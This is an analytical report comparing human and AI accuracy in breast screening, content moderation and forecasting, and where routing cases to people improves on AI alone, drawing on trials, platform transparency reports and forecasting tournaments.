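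In the second stage, this policy was right on 74.9% of statements, 1.6 percentage points more than GPT-4o alone. People who saw the AI's probability for every statement and made all the decisions were right 72.3% of the time, and people without AI 68.9%. Hiding the AI's probabilities from people on the cases they received made almost no difference (74.7%), so nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. The participants' main mistake, unlike the radiologists', was being too confident in their own judgement. They gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight.

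The researchers later recalculated the policy for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026 that was given internet access. They assumed people would respond to a given AI probability as they had before.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of the AI alone** | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| **Share of statements sent to people** | 45.5% | 13.9% |
| **Predicted gain over the AI alone** | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |

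The share of statements sent to people became much smaller, and their average advantage on those statements, calculated by dividing the gain by that share, also fell from about 5 points to about 3. The remaining advantage may partly reflect faulty reference answers. When the researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol and the reference disagreed, 12 of the reference answers were wrong or ambiguous.

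### Breast screening and double reading

In the UK and much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), a practice called double reading. If they disagree, a third reader or a meeting of specialists decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

Accuracy is a poor measure for breast screening because so few of the women have cancer. In one British dataset 1.6% did, so a system that called every woman healthy would be right 98.4% of the time. Researchers instead report sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of healthy women whom it clears.

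CoDoC is a router for such decisions, designed to work with any existing diagnostic AI. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built it at Google and DeepMind and described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022). CoDoC leaves the diagnostic AI unchanged, whereas learning to defer trains the AI and the router together. Its only input is the AI's score for how suspicious a scan looks. To set it up, a hospital needs the AI's score and the clinicians' decision for each past case, along with whether the patient turned out to have the disease.

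Suppose a hospital has past mammograms from 1,000 women, all with scores just above the level at which the AI recommends a recall, and 20 of the women had cancer. The AI would recall all 1,000. The radiologists recalled 15 of the women with cancer and 80 of the 980 without it, so sending such cases to radiologists would mean missing five cancers and avoiding 900 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the hospital weighs sensitivity against specificity, which it has to decide in advance. CoDoC makes this comparison across the whole range of scores and sends radiologists the cases in any band where they do better under the hospital's weighting. It smooths the data first, because a hospital may have only a few cancers at any given score. With fewer than about 1,000 past cases, this smoothing made CoDoC more accurate on new patients than a plain search for the best thresholds.

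*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed decision referral, which uses two thresholds. The AI classifies mammograms with very low scores as normal and those with very high scores as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. The researchers simulated this method on past German mammograms, including 82,851 from two screening sites whose data had not been used to train the AI. Vara, the company that developed the AI, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

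| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| **British data (Dvijotham and colleagues)** | | |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| **German data (Leibig and colleagues)** | | |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
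| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The two halves of the table are not comparable, because the studies counted different cancers. The British figures include every cancer among 25,856 women that a biopsy confirmed within 39 months. The German figures include only cancers that double reading had found, so they count those that the AI missed and a radiologist found, but not those that the AI found and both radiologists missed. This makes the German radiologists look better relative to the AI than they probably were.

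Both methods substantially reduced radiologists' reading work. CoDoC cut human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman when set to produce fewer false positives. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than with double reading, though the specificities in the table imply a reduction nearer 20%. In the German simulation, the AI correctly cleared 63% of mammograms without a radiologist.

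The other CoDoC setting would find about one more cancer than double reading for every 2,000 women screened, but it would also raise about 20 more false alarms. The researchers still count this as an improvement because their statistical test allowed specificity to fall by up to 5 points. In a screening programme, a 5-point drop would add about 49 false alarms per 1,000 women, more than the total from double reading now.

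### What radiologists added to the AI

In CoDoC, human readers improved on the AI's results mainly by clearing healthy women whom the AI would have recalled. Among 1,000 British women, about 16 of whom have cancer, the AI alone would find 10.4 cancers and raise 60 false alarms. CoDoC, set for fewer false alarms, would find 10.9 cancers and raise about 31.

The same pattern is stronger in an American dataset, where a different AI, from New York University, cleared only 70.0% of healthy women, against 84.5% for radiologists and 90.9% for the two combined. The combination found as many cancers as the radiologists, but the test data contained only about 30 cancers, so the combination's sensitivity is very uncertain.

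The AI was significantly worse than the first reader at clearing healthy British women over 70, a group that can be identified before the mammogram is read. CoDoC sent more of these women's mammograms to people, even though it never received the women's ages. The combined system still did not outperform the reader on this group. Sending all their mammograms to a radiologist might improve specificity, but Dvijotham and colleagues did not test that rule. They also found this pattern while examining several groups, so it needs checking on new data.

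Their tuberculosis results show how the cases where humans outperform AI can disappear as AI improves. In Dhaka, three radiologists and five commercial AI systems read chest X-rays to decide who needed a genetic test for tuberculosis, and the test results served as the reference answers. CoDoC raised the specificity of three of the systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but it did not improve the two most accurate ones. Even when the researchers let CoDoC choose up to ten separate bands of scores and fit them directly to the test cases, it gained almost nothing with those two systems.

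That is good evidence that the two best systems' scores could not be used to find a useful set of cases where radiologists do better. A router with other information, such as a patient's symptoms, might still find one. Routing can also help when an AI is more accurate than people. All five systems were more accurate than the radiologists, and CoDoC still improved three of them.

### Trials of AI-supported screening

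The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI in a working screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University, which ran the trial. The final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues).

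AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers, mainly small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. It cut the reading workload by 44% without raising the number of false positives, according to Nordic Life Science's *AI: Fewer missed cancer cases in breast cancer screening*.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. The final results therefore focus on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. HealthDay (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which works out at about 82 and 93 cancers. A difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The trial was large enough to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but not large enough to show that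 it was better. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports 16% fewer invasive interval cancers with AI, which is encouraging but rests on even fewer cases.

AI-supported screening was significantly more sensitive than double reading. Double reading found 73.8% of the cancers known by the end of follow-up, according to the medical reference service epocrates, while AI-supported screening found about 80%, judging by the figures above. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

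In the German PRAIM study, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) observed Vara's decision-referral software in routine use. The study covered 463,094 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of whom had AI-supported screening. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software labelled some as normal and warned radiologists if they were about to dismiss one it had scored as highly suspicious. Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, while recalls were about the same (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). The warnings led to 204 cancer diagnoses, which are fairly direct examples of the AI correcting a radiologist. But the radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed.

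MASAI and PRAIM provide strong evidence for using AI in breast screening, but much weaker evidence about where radiologists outperform it. At least one radiologist read every mammogram in both studies, often after seeing the AI's output, so the results do not separate the cancers a radiologist would have found alone from those found with the AI's help.

Records from ordinary hospital practice have a similar limit. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 American radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the AI 97% of the time when it reported no clot and 84% of the time when it reported one. They rejected 30% of its positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when the AI was right or begun to over-rely on it.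 Agreement rates can't show which, and the death rate among patients, which didn't change, is too crude a measure to settle it.

### Which findings each side catches

Breast density, age and the availability of earlier mammograms could define a niche for human readers, because a clinic knows them before anyone reads the new images. Tumour type is known only after a biopsy, which is too late to decide who should read the images. Small lump size is also hard to use, because a router that relies on the AI to detect lumps will not send a person the cases where the AI missed one.

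The clearest results on type and size favour the AI. In the German simulation, decision referral found more cancers than a single radiologist in these groups:

- **Cancers that had not invaded surrounding tissue:** 4.9 percentage points more, against 2.5 for invasive cancers
- **Calcifications (small calcium deposits):** 4.4 points more, against 1.9 for masses
- **Breasts of medium density:** between 1.8 and 4.5 points more

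Sensitivity also rose for lesions of every size. These gains come from mammograms on which the AI's confident verdict replaced a radiologist's, and they equal the cancers that only the AI caught minus any that it wrongly cleared. When the AI had to decide every case, it missed more cancers than radiologists did in several groups. The human advantage that Leibig and colleagues found therefore depended mostly on the AI's uncertainty, and sending the uncertain cases to radiologists removed the losses.

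Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram from both AI and radiologists, so human readers do not necessarily do better on dense breasts. In MASAI, the gain in sensitivity with AI-supported screening was consistent across levels of breast density, so the trial does not support a rule that sends all women with dense breasts to a second reader.

Radiologists also compare a new mammogram with earlier ones, which many AI systems can't do. This should help them recognise a harmless spot that has not changed for years, and it may explain some of their success in clearing false alarms. But it has not given radiologists a general lead. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations, *ESR Essentials* (2025), describe an AI that outperformed 61% of 101 radiologists across nine datasets without access to earlier mammograms. Radiologists could still be better at finding tumours that are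 visible only as a change between two images, because an average would not show this.

According to the same recommendations, the comparison can depend on how researchers measure radiologists' performance. In a review of 16 studies, AI had a higher AUROC than radiologists who read mammograms for an experiment (0.87 against 0.81), but the two performed about equally when researchers used radiologists' decisions from real screening programmes. Radiologists in an experiment may lack the usual records, or may behave differently because their decisions affect no patient. An experiment can therefore miss cases where radiologists outperform AI in the clinic.

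The chest X-ray experiment offers little guidance on patients with several abnormalities at once, because Agarwal and colleagues considered each abnormality separately when working out who should decide it. They did not account for how one finding might change the interpretation of another.

Radiologists have had their largest lead on rare and difficult conditions, at least over general-purpose models that can interpret images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) gave 50 hard diagnostic cases to radiologists and to five leading models of the time. Fully qualified radiologists were right 83% of the time and trainees 45%, while the best model, GPT-5, was right 30% of the time. That 53-point gap is far larger than any in the screening studies, but GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and later models may have closed much of it. The researchers also selected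 the cases for their difficulty, which a hospital can't do with patients who have no diagnosis yet. To send such cases to radiologists, a router would need some sign that a scan is unusual before anyone has identified the disease, and it won't get one from a model that confidently mistakes a rare condition for a common one.

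## Content moderation

Content moderators decide whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and usually the only check on their decision is another person's reading of the same rules. This makes it much harder to show that people are right where an AI is wrong than in radiology, where doctors can check some of their judgements against a biopsy or a blood test.

On a large platform, software scores new posts for signs of a violation. The software may be a keyword filter, a classifier trained on past decisions, or a language model with the written policy in its instructions. The platform removes some posts at once because of their score and sends others to a queue for human moderators, who have time to review only a small share. Users also report posts that the software missed. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal to the platform and, in the EU, take the dispute to an independent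 body.

The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a common way to divide moderation between language models and human experts. The models decide easy cases alone. On hard cases, where intent is unclear or cultural context matters, they suggest reasons for an expert to consider. This division works only if people judge the hard cases better than models do.

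### What platforms' error figures measure

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. They must also file a statement of reasons for each restriction they impose. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports of eight platforms for July to December 2025, along with 630 million of these statements.

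In the table, precision is the share of flagged posts that broke the rules. Recall, which radiologists call sensitivity, is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flagged.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Facebook** | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| **Instagram** | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| **LinkedIn** | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| **Pinterest** | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| **Snapchat** | 84% | 94% | 95% |
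| **TikTok** | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| **X** | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| **YouTube (user content)** | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| **YouTube (ads)** | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook can report an accuracy of 100% while missing almost half of the violations because nearly all posts are harmless, just as nearly all women in breast screening are healthy. TikTok seems to have counted something different, since its three percentages are consistent only if correct decisions to leave a post up make up at most about 3% of the cases. Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same set of decisions, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least 89.6%, which is higher than the accuracy it reports.

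Recall is the hardest of the three to interpret. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok's 93.8% is the share of violating content that automated systems acted on without prior human review. Violations that nobody noticed would probably not lower that figure, but a random sample can reveal them. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, to be unsafe under Bluesky's policy.

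It is often unclear which decisions a machine made. TikTok marked 91% of its statements as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because X had usually acted on the day of the post. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their statements as fully automated. Platforms and regulators were still discussing such inconsistencies on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

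Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* also gives worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Both figures are lower than the EU ones for automated moderation, but the two sets cover different countries and periods, so human moderators may not be the reason for the difference.

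Appeals suggest far higher error rates. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes that users brought to this independent body between April 2025 and March 2026. Its experts examined the content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. In another 7,378 cases the platform never supplied the content, so the centre decided for the user by default, without judging who was right.

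TikTok reported that 2.4% of its automated removals were wrong, while the centre overturned 49% of the 83 TikTok removals it examined. Both numbers could be correct, because people mostly dispute decisions they think are mistaken. Even a small error rate can leave many mistakes to dispute. If TikTok's rates apply to all of the 112 million removals it reported, its automated systems wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months.

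The centre's results point to a class of posts worth sending to people, which platforms can recognise in advance. When users had reported a post as hate speech and then disputed the platform's decision to leave it up, the centre's experts disagreed with the platform in 70% of 1,433 cases. But the report doesn't separate the platforms' human decisions from their automated ones, and the experts supply both the human judgement and the reference answer, so the result can't show that people outperform AI.

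### People and models on the same posts

A proper comparison has people and models judge the same items. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) did this for brand safety, which means keeping advertisements away from content the advertiser dislikes. All four authors work at Zefr, an ad-verification company with a commercial interest in the results. Professional reviewers and six models judged up to the first minute of each of 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The videos fell into three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content.

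The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human reviewers** | 98% | 97% | 0.98 | $974 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 84% | 98% | 0.91 | $56 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite** | 87% | 95% | 0.91 | $28 |
| **GPT-4o** | 94% | 83% | 0.87 | $419 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash found slightly more of the risky videos than people did, but people were better at clearing harmless ones, as they were in breast screening. The published rates imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly flagged about 150 of the 677 safe videos, while people wrongly flagged about 16. Human review cost about 65 cents per video, compared with 2 to 4 cents for the two Gemini models.

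Some of that gap comes from the method. Each model answered a series of yes-or-no questions about a video, such as whether it featured alcohol. One "yes" was enough to flag the whole category, so a single mistaken "yes" could cause a false alarm. The reference answers also favoured the human reviewers, because they were the reviewers' own labels, with corrections by a senior colleague who checked a sample. A model was marked wrong whenever it disagreed with a label that the colleague had left unchanged. The true human advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests, and all of these models are now old.

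Newer models did much better on short English posts. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (Chou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisions of seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, with those of Bluesky's moderation service. Two of the researchers also judged 520 posts that Bluesky had labelled rude and 786 random unlabelled posts. On rudeness, the models matched Bluesky's decisions on 84% to 91% of posts, while the human judges agreed with one another on 83% to 92%. The three models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card did about as well as the larger ones.

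When judging whether these posts are rude, a person would disagree with a good model about as often as with another person, so there is little sign of a human advantage. The models did less well on intolerance and threats. On posts where all the human judges agreed, the models almost never flagged a harmless one, but their recall was as low as 72%.

These posts were also unusually easy to judge out of context, because Chou and colleagues left out replies, images, links, mentions of other users and everything not in English. These exclusions remove most of the situations in which people are thought to understand a post better than a model does.

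### Irony, slurs, dialects and new evasions

People outperform keyword filters on ambiguous words. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions in 24 Reddit communities, all from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. About one action in seven was part of a dispute in which different moderators, some of them bots, had approved and removed the same content. In 87% of these disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision, usually restoring a comment that the bot had removed. For example, one filter removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because it banned a word fragment connected with transgender topics.

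Language models have narrowed this human advantage because they don't depend on isolated words. Alipour and colleagues gave six models a comment and its community's rules, and compared their answers with the moderators' final decision. The best model, Llama 70B, had an F1 score of 0.59 on cases where people had overruled a bot and 0.61 on undisputed cases that only people had handled, so it did almost as well on the comments that the bots had misjudged. Both scores are low, though, since guessing would score about 0.5. Ambiguous words also still caused some errors in the Zefr study, where two models classified a video about a lawn-care company called "grass dealer" as drug content.

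Human judges more plausibly have an advantage on irony and trolling, since a moderator may know the user or the community's jokes. Trolling made up almost 10% of the Reddit cases on which moderators disagreed, but only 5% of the undisputed ones. On the disputed cases, Llama 70B's score fell to 0.51, and GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash also did worse. Alipour and colleagues conclude that experienced moderators should oversee such decisions. As evidence, they report that the moderator who reversed a decision had on average 51 days more experience than the one who made it.

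When one moderator approves a comment and another removes it, exactly one of them matches the final decision. Individual moderators in these two-person disputes are therefore right half the time by this measure, and the model's score of 0.51 is no worse. The experiment shows that these cases are hard for models, but not that they are easier for people. It also gave the models none of the surrounding conversation and included no leading model.

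Evidence on reclaimed slurs, quotation and counter-speech (posts that answer hate speech) is mostly anecdotal. In a 2022 study by Lai and colleagues, a classifier flagged a comment by a Pakistani user who was complaining that they had been banned for using a slur for Pakistanis. A person can easily see that the user is quoting the word and belongs to the group it refers to. A current language model might detect this too, but the Zefr and Bluesky studies did not score such posts separately. Chou and colleagues also excluded replies, which is the form counter-speech often takes.

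The case for human moderators is somewhat stronger in dialects and languages with little training data. Levi and colleagues found that models did worse on videos that weren't in English. For example, all the models classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. But Levi and colleagues don't report how well people did in each language, and a moderator who doesn't speak the language has no advantage. The Digital Services Act should provide better evidence, because it requires platforms to report accuracy for each of the EU's 24 official languages, but only Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24. X covered seven, and three other platforms reported by country instead.

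Human moderators may have an advantage on breaking events because a model's training data and the written policy both predate them. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that AI can only look backward, so people have to interpret anything new. This is a weak reason to expect a human advantage where a platform can add a note about the event to the model's instructions. A useful test would compare people and models on posts from the first few hours of an event, before anyone has written the note.

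Models have become clearly better at detecting new evasions, such as a fresh code word for an ethnic group. Chou and colleagues describe an earlier system, HateGuard, which used GPT-4 to detect new kinds of hate speech on Twitter. It adapted to new terms faster than trained classifiers, with F1 scores between 0.90 and 0.99. People may still be the first to notice a new code word, but once they have described it to a model, they no longer need to judge every post that contains it.

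### Conditional delegation

Even where people judge better than AI, a platform needs a way to send them the right posts. It could send those the model is least confident about, but in *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for AI moderators, the models' stated confidence was on average higher than their accuracy. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes training a second model to predict from a language model's output when its decision is wrong, and weighing the cost of an error against the cost of a review. Any such method also has to limit the number of posts it sends to what human reviewers can handle.

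Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, had people decide in advance where to trust the model. A person wrote a list of keywords, and the system reported a comment only if it contained one of them and the model predicted that it was toxic. Even a word as ordinary as "you" worked well as a keyword because the model was good at telling when it was part of a personal attack, even though a filter that reported every comment containing "you" would be useless.

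The researchers recruited 240 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each wrote at least ten rules, for either Wikipedia comments or Reddit comments. The model had been trained on other Wikipedia comments, but not on Reddit comments. Some participants could search the comments and see the model's predictions. Others saw no predictions and wrote ordinary keyword filters, which reported every comment containing a listed word.

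On both sites, the model's reports were more precise with people's rules than without them. On Wikipedia, the combination was also more precise than the keyword filters alone. On Reddit, it did not beat the filters, because the model was too weak there for its predictions to add much. Showing participants a list of the words that most often influenced the model made the results on Reddit worse, because it encouraged them to choose a common swear word that Reddit users often write without hostility.

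Some of the gain in precision came from reporting fewer comments. Raising the model's threshold can also raise precision, although on Reddit a threshold of 0.93 still gave a precision of only 58%. The experiment took no action on comments outside the rules, so it didn't test whether people would judge them better than the model. It does show that people without expertise can find areas where a model is reliable, which is half of what a router needs. The 2022 model was far weaker than current ones, and people would have to write new rules for each new model.

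### When moderators disagree

All of these comparisons depend on someone's decision about which posts broke the rules. Suppose two moderators disagree about 10 posts in 100, and the first moderator's answers serve as the reference. The first moderator then scores 100% and the second 90%, even if both are equally good. A model that gives the same answers as the second moderator also scores 90%, and the 10 disputed posts appear to be cases where humans outperform the model.

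Changes in how people label posts can also shift the results. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured share of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. A model whose behaviour stayed the same could seem to improve or worsen after such a change.

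Researchers can check whether a moderation decision follows a platform's written policy without settling what the platform should allow. Appeals Centre Europe judges disputes this way. People can apply a policy fairly consistently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, two of the researchers independently judged posts under Bluesky's policy and agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A third researcher settled the disagreements. The researchers judged 16% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated to be safe, so a platform's past decisions are a poor substitute for judging posts afresh under its policy.

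*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* argues that moderation also involves deliberation, appeals and interpreting a community's values, which a written policy can't fully capture. The Reddit data give this some support. On disputed cases, Llama 70B typically agreed with moderators between about 46% and 60% of the time, depending on the community, even though it had each community's rules. A policy that refers to offensiveness also leaves room for cultural differences, which matter for the safety questions discussed later.

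The reply still seems right for the narrower purpose of testing whether people or models follow the policy more closely, which researchers can do fairly with a new panel that judges the answers blind. That test can't show that people understand a community's values better, because any panel chosen to judge those values would bring its own. For some of their results, Chou and colleagues scored only the posts on which every panel member agreed. This makes the reference more reliable but leaves out the disputed posts that platforms most want people to review.

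## Forecasting

Unlike content moderation, forecasting doesn't need a person to decide the reference answer. People and AI systems each give a probability that something will happen by a certain date, and both are scored by the same rule once the outcome is known. If the AI answers before the event, it can't have seen the outcome in its training data.

The usual rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores:

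- **if the event happens:** (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- **if it doesn't:** (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Someone who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A forecast of 70% is neither right nor wrong, so a human niche in forecasting is a class of questions on which people have a better average score than the AI.

### ForecastBench

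ForecastBench regularly gives AI systems new questions and compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics.

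People were clearly ahead at first. *ForecastBench* (2025) reports 2024 results in which the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), the public's had 0.121, and no AI system matched the superforecasters. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, still found superforecasters ahead of the best model they tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. In April 2026, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, reported in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% higher than the superforecasters'.

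The gap between AI systems and superforecasters closed within months. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI systems had already matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In August, Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions, with 76.6 points to their 75.6. Epoch AI explains that 100 is a perfect score on this scale and 50 is an uninformed guess.

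But the superforecasters' side of this comparison comes from 39 people who each forecast once, on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the data (Dominus, 2026). Only 57 of their market questions have resolved, and the current AI systems answered different questions. ForecastBench makes the scores comparable by subtracting the Brier score of the market price on each question. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, an improvement of 0.017 (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.035). Cassi's system improved on the market by 0.022 (0.006 to 0.040) on the questions it answered.

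That is reasonable evidence that the superforecasters of 2024 and the AI systems of 2026 are about equally good overall, but it can't show where people do better, because the two groups answered none of the same questions. Counting the opportunity and the risk of deferral requires answers from both judges on the same cases.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally improve their accuracy by discussing questions in teams. This is a fair reason not to call the result parity with superforecasters at their best. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

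### The Metaculus tournaments

The forecasting platform Metaculus provides a better comparison because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Its team of ten Pro Forecasters, chosen for their strong records, competes against the ten best bots, which are AI systems that search for news and then forecast. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts.

Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column below converts each average score into the probability the bots would have given the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 80%.

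| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| **Q3 2024** | −11.3 | 71.5% |
| **Q4 2024** | −8.9 | 73.2% |
| **Q1 2025** | −17.7 | 67.0% |
| **Q2 2025** | −20.0 | 65.5% |
| **Spring 2026** | −1.25 | 79.0% |
| **Summer 2026** | −0.26 | 79.8% |

Wilson published the newest of these figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December 2026. The summer difference is far from significant (p = 0.935), but that p-value implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so either side could still have a modest lead. Individual people did somewhat better than the team result suggests. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

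In spring, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the 99 shared questions, according to Metaculus, but the average scores were nearly equal because many of the bots' wins were larger. A more confident forecaster can easily produce this pattern. Suppose the Pros give an event 95% and the bots give it 90%. If it happens, the Pros win by 5 points, and if it doesn't, they lose by 69. They could win nine such questions out of ten and still do worse overall. A router that chose whoever usually had the better forecast would therefore sometimes choose the side with the lower average score.

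The results by question type are the closest thing to a search for a niche.

| | Bots' score, Q2 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yes-or-no** | −14.8 | −2.5 | 63 |
| **Multiple-choice** | −32.9 | −5.0 | 9 |
| **Numeric** | −23.2 | +3.5 | 21 |

Humans may still have an advantage on multiple-choice questions. Anyone can recognise these questions in advance, and bots did worst on them in both of these seasons and in Q1 2025. But nine questions are far too few to establish a 5-point advantage. If scores vary as much on multiple-choice questions as they did across the whole spring tournament, an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of that size would require about 100 questions. Metaculus advises giving these breakdowns little weight.

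The bots in the spring tournament also used models that are no longer the best. The winner, GreeneiBot2, used GPT-5 for some of its searches, and the best of Metaculus's own bots used GPT-5.1.

AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, a separate competition open to the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that they held five of the top ten places, including first, in August 2026. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but still describes the Cup as more like an exhibition match than a strict test.

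### Questions on which people may still be ahead

Conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election, are probably the most promising class for finding a human advantage. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. In November 2026, the experts Alexander spoke to still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but they would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. A router could identify these questions from their wording, but nobody has published the size of the current human advantage. The institute's researchers expected better measurements within a few months.

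Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions, while an AI system that the *Financial Times* tested only matched the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters were 100% sure of a cut, the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, but a 100% forecast beats a 90% forecast by only 0.01 in Brier score. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so a test that started in November 2024 could include only about 14 decisions by mid-2026. That is too few to show that humans are better at forecasting these decisions, especially when the evidence comes from a company that sells human forecasts.

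The explanation behind the claim is still worth testing. According to its written reasoning, the AI relied heavily on market prices, so its forecast would tend to move with the market. People might do better just after a shock, when markets overreact. Good Judgment gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023, after which markets bet against further rate rises. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Researchers could define such moments in advance, such as the week after a price moves by more than 20 points, and compare people with the AI on all of them.

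De Neufville mentions that AI forecasters can't always read web pages that people can, particularly pages that depend on JavaScript. A question whose key evidence is on such a page could go to a person, although better software would probably remove this advantage. People don't necessarily have an advantage on subjects that get little coverage. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's documents, which few human forecasters could do without help.

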